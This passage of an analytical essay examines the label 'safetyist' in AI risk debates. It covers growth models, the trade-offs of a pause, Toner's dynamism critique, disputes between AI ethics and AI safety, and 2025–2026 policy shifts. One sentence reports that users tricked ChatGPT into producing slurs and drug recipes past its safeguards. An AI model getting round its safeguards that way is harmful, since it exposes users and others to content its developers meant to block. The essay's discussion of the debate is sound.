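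The model covers only a balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, speeding up everything else can reduce the chance of survival to zero. They also say that favouring vaccines over technologies for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down research in general. People who want to pause the most capable AI are proposing something similarly selective, since work on alignment and vaccines would continue. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* discusses the model under the heading "Why faster may be safer", but it needs a further argument to get from growth in general to AI.

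The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, as in Russian roulette, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and never doing them is safest. If experiments become more dangerous when people rush them, speed raises the risk. Many fears about superintelligence are about transition risk, because the worry is that a company will build a system it can't control. In their updated version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This conclusion is again about technology as a whole.

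They also assume that the planner makes the best possible choices. In a 2019 forum discussion of the early model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. That objection applies well to a race between AI companies or between the United States and China. The model is not a case against regulation either, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that growth lowers risk largely because "it hastens the day when regulation is severe".

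The model is a good argument against halting all technological progress for safety, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that pausing advanced AI would be dangerous.

### A worked example

To illustrate how a delay could be weighed, suppose that advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A one-year delay would then result in 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion).

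If the delay cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the 6 million lost to it. If it cuts the risk by a full point, it saves 80 million. Anyone who makes this comparison is trading safety off against other goods, whatever the result. Someone who rules out any delay regardless of the figures is treating progress as a sacred value.

Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and a delay might even increase it if less careful developers used the time to catch up. Two people can therefore make the same calculation honestly and reach different conclusions about a pause.

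The example also counts only people alive today, while many people who worry about existential risk count future generations too. If there would be a thousand future people for every living one, and extinction would prevent all their lives, the break-even point falls to about 0.000075 percentage points. Almost any reduction in risk then justifies a year's delay, and someone who reasons this way may be as hard to persuade as someone who refuses to do the calculation. They don't hold safety sacred in Lukianoff and Haidt's sense, but a critic could fairly say that the distinction makes little difference in practice.

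### Toner's alternative

In her May 2025 essay, Toner argues that "safetyist" is the wrong criticism because the AI safety people she knows are enthusiastic early adopters of technology. She says they think in terms of expected value, multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability, and like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff, as venture capitalists do. Her evidence is an insider's impression rather than a survey, but Scott Alexander fits her description. In Astral Codex Ten, he complained in 2023 that American society excels at "strangling innovation", and joked that AI was the one problem its obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and wanted an exception for AI rather than more caution everywhere.

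Toner thinks the critics have noticed a real problem but given it the wrong name. She borrows two terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which distinguishes dynamists, who favour open-ended experiment, competition and adjustment by many independent people, from stasists, who want stability and central control, with detailed rules for everyone. Toner finds stasism in several of AI safety's favourite policies, including Bostrom's surveillance idea and the push for licensing, though she doesn't consider the field inherently stasist. Many people in it long assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be better, perhaps only one, because a few projects could coordinate more easily and governments could oversee them. Some also try to keep dangerous AI in few hands, or work backwards from one final state that would count as "victory".

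This criticism is more accurate because someone can weigh trade-offs carefully and still put too much trust in central control. But Toner argues that AI could also end a dynamic future by killing or disempowering people or by helping a few people seize power. She doesn't count it as success if governments prevent this by concentrating power themselves. She favours transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits and, with some precautions, open models. She admits she doesn't really have solutions, and her distinction doesn't determine how much central control to accept if these measures prove too weak.

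Jason Crawford rejects the choice between safetyism and anti-safetyism because he regards safety as one of the achievements of progress. Early cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. Engineers learned from such disasters only after people had been hurt, so he thinks it rational that developers now test more in advance. In a reply to readers of Roots of Progress, he said that good safety engineering had helped prevent casualties in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. He objects to an approval system whose officials have no incentive to balance costs and benefits.

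*A plea for solutionism on AI safety* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter replied that safe AI may be possible but very hard to build. The commenter argued that if one mistake could doom everyone, the practical solution might be to halt development until researchers know how to build AI safely. Crawford's history is little help in that case, since engineers could learn from a boiler explosion only because they survived it.

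### Do the worriers believe it?

Cowen suspects that many people who warn of catastrophe don't quite believe it. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, an August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he challenged them to buy put options, which pay out if the market falls. They could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year as insurance. Few do, and he suggested that the rest sense "deep down" that AI won't be so bad.

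Cowen was responding to the British journalist Tom Chivers, who had said he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen answered that in most bad scenarios there would be a visible catastrophe well before everyone died, and the puts would pay out then.

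Yglesias pointed out that the safetyists he knows give mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend call options, which pay out if the market rises sharply. They expect AI to transform the economy, and for an investor that matters more than the chance of extinction. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view isn't easier to tell apart from AI optimism.

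Cowen's challenge works against someone who expects a crash or a partial disaster first, but it is much weaker against someone who expects a boom and then a sudden loss of control. Put options also expire, so people who are unsure of the timing must keep buying them. Cowen is also testing whether people are sincere, not whether they hold safety sacred. If anything, Yglesias's examples count against the charge of safetyism, because people who put safety above everything would be unlikely to recommend shares in a company that supplies the AI boom.

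The earlier dispute between Cowen and Alexander was about uncertainty. Cowen wrote in 2023 that nobody had foreseen the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and he thought people who argue themselves into fearing AI are under "an illusion of predictability". He wrote that every specific future is a distant possibility, and that extinction is only one of them. Alexander called this reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy".

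Alexander asked readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders. Listing a hundred possibilities, only one of which is that the crew kills everyone, wouldn't make the danger 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and anyone can lengthen the list. Past cases don't settle the risk from AI either, because the answer depends on which ones are used. No major invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a risk near 100%.

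Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%, because the answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He raises the same objection to the list of a hundred. Cowen could also argue, more defensibly, that if nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can be confident about what a pause will do either. That would be a reason to doubt particular policies, but not to dismiss the danger.

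### What Haidt and Lukianoff say about AI

Haidt himself now campaigns for restrictions on technology. Fortune (2025) lists his four rules for childhood: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and "far more unsupervised play and independence". Australia has banned social media for children under 16, and France and Malaysia have also passed bans, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026).

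Haidt can consistently want children to have more freedom offline and less online if, as he believes, phones displace the experiences that make children stronger. But critics can use his idea of antifragility to argue against him. *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media*, an episode of Tyler Cowen's podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, raised the possibility that resilient children will adapt to the new technology more easily than Haidt expects.

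Haidt is even more wary of AI. In *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, published in his newsletter After Babel in November 2025, he told parents to give their children no AI companions or AI toys, because chatbots would replace the friendships children need. In a March 2026 lecture, reported in MIT's *Personal tech, social media, and the "decline of humanity"* (2026), he said people around the world were becoming "less intelligent, less happy, less competent", and that on current trends AI would speed up the decline. Brookings' *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026) reports that he sees AI as the largest disrupter of childhood yet. These worries are about attention, friendship and mental health rather than extinction.

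Lukianoff has written about AI from a free-speech perspective. In "Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?", an article for Reason, he calls for transparency, competition and open debate to protect free inquiry from algorithms that shape what people see and know. Neither he nor Haidt appears to have commented publicly on the use of "safetyism" against people who worry about AI.

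## What does the label do to the argument about AI?

Critics who call someone a safetyist often explain why that person is afraid before showing that the fear is mistaken. The writer C. S. Lewis named this habit "Bulverism" in the 1940s. Explaining someone's fear proves little, because a frightened person may still be right.

### Diagnosis before refutation

In his attack on *AI 2027* in From the New World, Brian Chau says he had thought the scenario "more deserving of derisive tweets than formal rebuttals". After his remark about mental illness he adds "Goldwater rule be damned", a reference to the rule that American psychiatrists shouldn't diagnose public figures they haven't examined. His argument about S-curves comes only after this, and it doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

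In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023) describes a public conversation full of "hysterical fear and paranoia". He divides the people who want regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. The names come from Prohibition, which devout Christians campaigned for and bootleggers profited from. He thinks some apparent Baptists are also Bootleggers because, he says, AI safety experts and ethicists are "paid to be doomers", and he compares the movement to California's cults.

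Yet Andreessen also writes that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and that their arguments deserve an answer "on their merits". He answers that AI is only mathematics and code, so it isn't alive and can't have goals. This is a weak argument, since a chess program isn't alive and still plays to win. He also asks what evidence would show that the fear was wrong, which is a fair question. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but that applies equally to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of its links to people supposedly paid to attack AI and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

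A fearful temperament is also a poor explanation for Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, though he is only one case. He is now among the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, but he began as an enthusiast. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes him from around 1998 declaring that "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" was the temporary definition of good. (The Singularity is the moment when machines surpass humans and change becomes explosive.) In 2001 he began working on how to design a benevolent AI, and he never found an answer that satisfied him.

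People in AI safety also offer psychological explanations for their opponents' views. Häggström speculates that some researchers in AI ethics dismiss existential risk because they have mocked science fiction at the start of so many talks that they have come to believe their own jokes. But he first spends several pages arguing that the risk is real, and that argument does not depend on the psychology, which he calls the most speculative part of his essay.

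### From a worry to a doctrine

A reader wrote in the discussion at The Roots of Progress that "all the AI safetyists believe in a centralized approach", and added that Yudkowsky had suggested using nuclear weapons against countries that tolerated rogue developers. The comment takes a name for people who share a worry and attributes one view about government to all of them. Toner, who criticises the same tendency from close to the field, finds it in "many (though certainly not all)" parts of the AI safety community she describes. In Time in 2023, Yudkowsky made the drastic proposal that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and run some risk of nuclear war in doing so, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons.

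The word's meaning can shift further. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Make Yourself Human Again*, a talk summary, lists safetyism as one of four positions on AI and says its final aim is a single AI that controls the world to prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. The speaker calls this totalitarian. But a safetyist in Yglesias's sense only thinks that AI has a nontrivial chance of causing extinction, and many people who think so would be horrified by an AI that ruled the world.

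### Three things called safety

"Safety" also has several meanings in this debate. Introducing "Against Safetyism" in Pirate Wires, Mike Solana dismissed complaints about "racist computers" and the idea of "firebombing data centers" in a single sentence, then criticised "the AI safety people". Andreessen's manifesto also groups different concerns together. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of enemies, which contains twelve names for what he considers one campaign against technology. The list starts with "existential risk" and later includes "trust and safety", which is what internet companies call the departments that moderate content. That June, according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023), he had already linked the old quarrels over social media moderation to the new ones over AI and rejected both as the imposition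 of a "niche morality".

A company that trains its chatbot not to produce slurs is protecting users from offence and itself from embarrassment. A moderator who deletes a post is deciding what people may say to one another. A researcher who tests whether a model would help someone make a pathogen is trying to prevent mass death. Lukianoff and Haidt's complaint about concept creep applies to much of the chatbot training and some of the moderation, but not to the pathogen testing, because the danger there is physical.

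Treating the two concerns as one also misdescribes the people who hold them. Those who work on bias and those who work on catastrophe belong largely to separate communities, which Häggström calls AI ethics and AI safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms were nearly synonymous until he joined OpenAI in 2022 and discovered that the two groups "despise each other". After the open letters of 2023, many ethicists complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, called existential risk a "ghost story". Häggström expected to find safety researchers complaining that talk of present harms drew attention away from extinction, but he found very few. He belongs mostly to the safety side, so his impression isn't neutral, but the quarrel is well documented. A critic who attacks the two groups as one movement blames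 each for views that it disputes in the other.

The ethicists' complaint assumes that the supply of attention is fixed, so that any attention AI safety gains is taken from AI ethics. Häggström points out that alarm about extinction might instead make people more interested in AI's effects generally, which would benefit both fields. He cites two early studies. Grunewald (2023) found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after the alarm of spring 2023, although so much else happened that year that the cause is uncertain. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who were first exposed to AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics.

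The two fields share one technical problem. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users tricked it into producing racist slurs and drug recipes that OpenAI had tried to prevent. Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, concluded that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs, which should worry both people who fear slurs and people who fear extinction.

Some campaigners now want to combine these causes, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports on the dispute over whether they should. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the AI safety movement will stay weak until it allies itself with people worried about jobs, surveillance and their children. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that existential risk would be the first concern dropped from such an "omnicause". If the alliance forms, critics will have better grounds for treating these worries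 as one movement, though they will still need to answer each worry separately.

Even without the merger, two camps would not include everyone in the debate. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* distinguishes people who fear far-future dangers, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes are already doing, and people who care mainly about profit or national security. Alliances among the camps also shift. In a public debate in June 2023, the AI scientist Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, argued alongside the ethicist Melanie Mitchell that AI posed no existential risk. Häggström would like the ethics and safety camps to unite against the accelerationists, but the philosopher Émile Torres groups safety with accelerationism because both grew out of the same futurist movements.

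### "Doomer", "accelerationist" and fair criticism

Other labels in the debate cause similar trouble. Landau-Taylor (2025) notes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that opponents coined "AI Doomers" and that many of the people it describes find it offensive. He uses the label anyway, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that campaigns for AI caution have sped AI up in the past and are about to do so again. This can be checked against the history, some of which supports him. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's warnings in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

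People can use "accelerationist" just as carelessly. In an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, a questioner at a Canadian parliamentary committee asked a witness for a yes or no on effective accelerationism, then described it as a plan to let industry regulate itself and "leave humanity to the vices of our benevolent AI overlords". Hardly anyone in the movement would accept that description, and at least one of its founders has defended safety engineering. Häggström lists Tyler Cowen among the accelerationists, although Cowen says he fully supports funding for AI safety.

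Critics can use "safetyism" fairly if they name the trade-off that someone is refusing. Another reader at The Roots of Progress came close by writing, "If we stop everything until we have guaranteed 'alignment', we will never proceed." The reader identifies a demand (a guarantee) and what people would lose by insisting on it (the benefits of AI). An advocate of caution can reply by saying how much risk would be acceptable, or by admitting that no amount would be.

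Most real criticism mixes dismissive remarks with specific objections. Matthew Petti, writing in Reason in September 2026, attributes the AI safety movement to "an almost religious belief" in superintelligence. He also argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the technology it needs to defend itself. This argument doesn't depend on the remark about religion. But it doesn't amount to a charge of safetyism, because Petti shows that caution may do harm without showing that its advocates refuse to consider the harm. One of them, Toner, raises the same worry about concentrated power. Chau also makes a specific point about regulation, citing an estimate that a business could need up to 1,140 hours to comply with a single federal reporting rule.

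### The Dial of Progress

In June 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why Cowen and Andreessen, whom he considered highly intelligent, were making arguments about AI risk that he found bizarrely poor. His essay "The Dial of Progress" suggests that they don't believe public debate can handle nuance. In their view, as he reconstructs it, society has a single dial for progress in everything from AI to housing and energy, and even a narrow warning about extinction turns the whole dial down. Officials then write rules that protect established companies and obstruct useful products without preventing the catastrophe. Anyone who believes this has a reason to cheer for progress everywhere and to judge statements by their effect on the dial rather than their accuracy.

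Mowshowitz compares this with Covid. Ideally, governments would have judged each measure separately, but most people argued for either more restrictions or fewer. Some kept arguing about details, and policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings became more sensible. Mowshowitz concludes that the single dial is partly real and that people can resist it. He would turn it up "on any practical margin", but wishes there were a second dial for AI alone. He proposed a bargain in which people who fear extinction would campaign harder for progress in housing, energy and medicine, while their critics would engage with the details of AI risk.

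The theory fits some uses of "safetyism" well, since people use the word to group worry about one technology with nuclear regulation and pandemic rules. In the passage of *Boom* that Cafe Hayek reprints, Hobart and Huber complain of "an obsession with existential risks" that extends from climate change to AI. Someone who worries about AI but wants more nuclear power doesn't clearly fit this grouping.

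Readers of the essay raised several objections. One argued that the public can follow more than one dial, and that debate over Covid became crude because elites on both sides assumed it couldn't. They said that masks didn't work when they could have said that masks were scarce and hospitals needed them first. If this reader is right, assuming that the public can follow only one dial helps to make it true. Another reader pointed out that Andreessen had opposed new housing, which is odd for someone who wants progress everywhere, and suggested that he was trying to attract start-ups and investors. A third thought that even if the dial was real, cheering for superintelligence made no sense when superintelligence was close and likely to be dangerous.

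The theory also has some of the fault it describes, since it attributes what Cowen and Andreessen say to a strategy they might not recognise. Mowshowitz presents it as a guess and asks for correction. Cowen's 2024 column is some evidence against it, because he separates safety work from the campaign to slow AI down. Someone who believed in a single dial would have little reason to do that.

### Has the label changed politics?

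The word "safety" lost official favour in 2025. At the AI summit in Paris that February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security.

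Lutnick conflated speech and technical testing in his remark, but the British government separated them. It said its institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on grave dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. When it renamed the institute, the government therefore dropped the kind of safety that critics of campus culture disliked and kept the kind that people called safetyists care about most.

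None of this shows that "safetyism" had any influence. Vance's complaint resembles the one critics make with the word, but a new American administration had just taken office, and both governments wanted investment and feared falling behind China. They might have made the same changes if nobody had used the term.

Events in 2026 also suggest that such language had not driven safety out of politics. In September the same American administration signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

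Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well in that month's midterm elections and the industry's groups did poorly. A lack of money can't explain the industry's losses, since one pro-industry network, Leading the Future, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring. But Transformer also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests and ballot measures.

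The label doesn't fit public opinion neatly either. In its article on "normies", Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. It also cites a 2025 survey by the group Seismic, in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. So the public is uneasy about AI, but mostly not for the reasons that make someone a safetyist. The activists don't fit a party, either. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley considers effective altruists nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

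No published survey or experiment appears to have isolated the effect of the word "safetyist". Friedrich's experiment comes closest, but it tested exposure to an idea, not to a label. A simple, direct test would be to give participants the same argument for slowing AI down, tell a random half that a "safetyist" wrote it and the rest that an "AI safety researcher" did, and compare how convincing each half found it.
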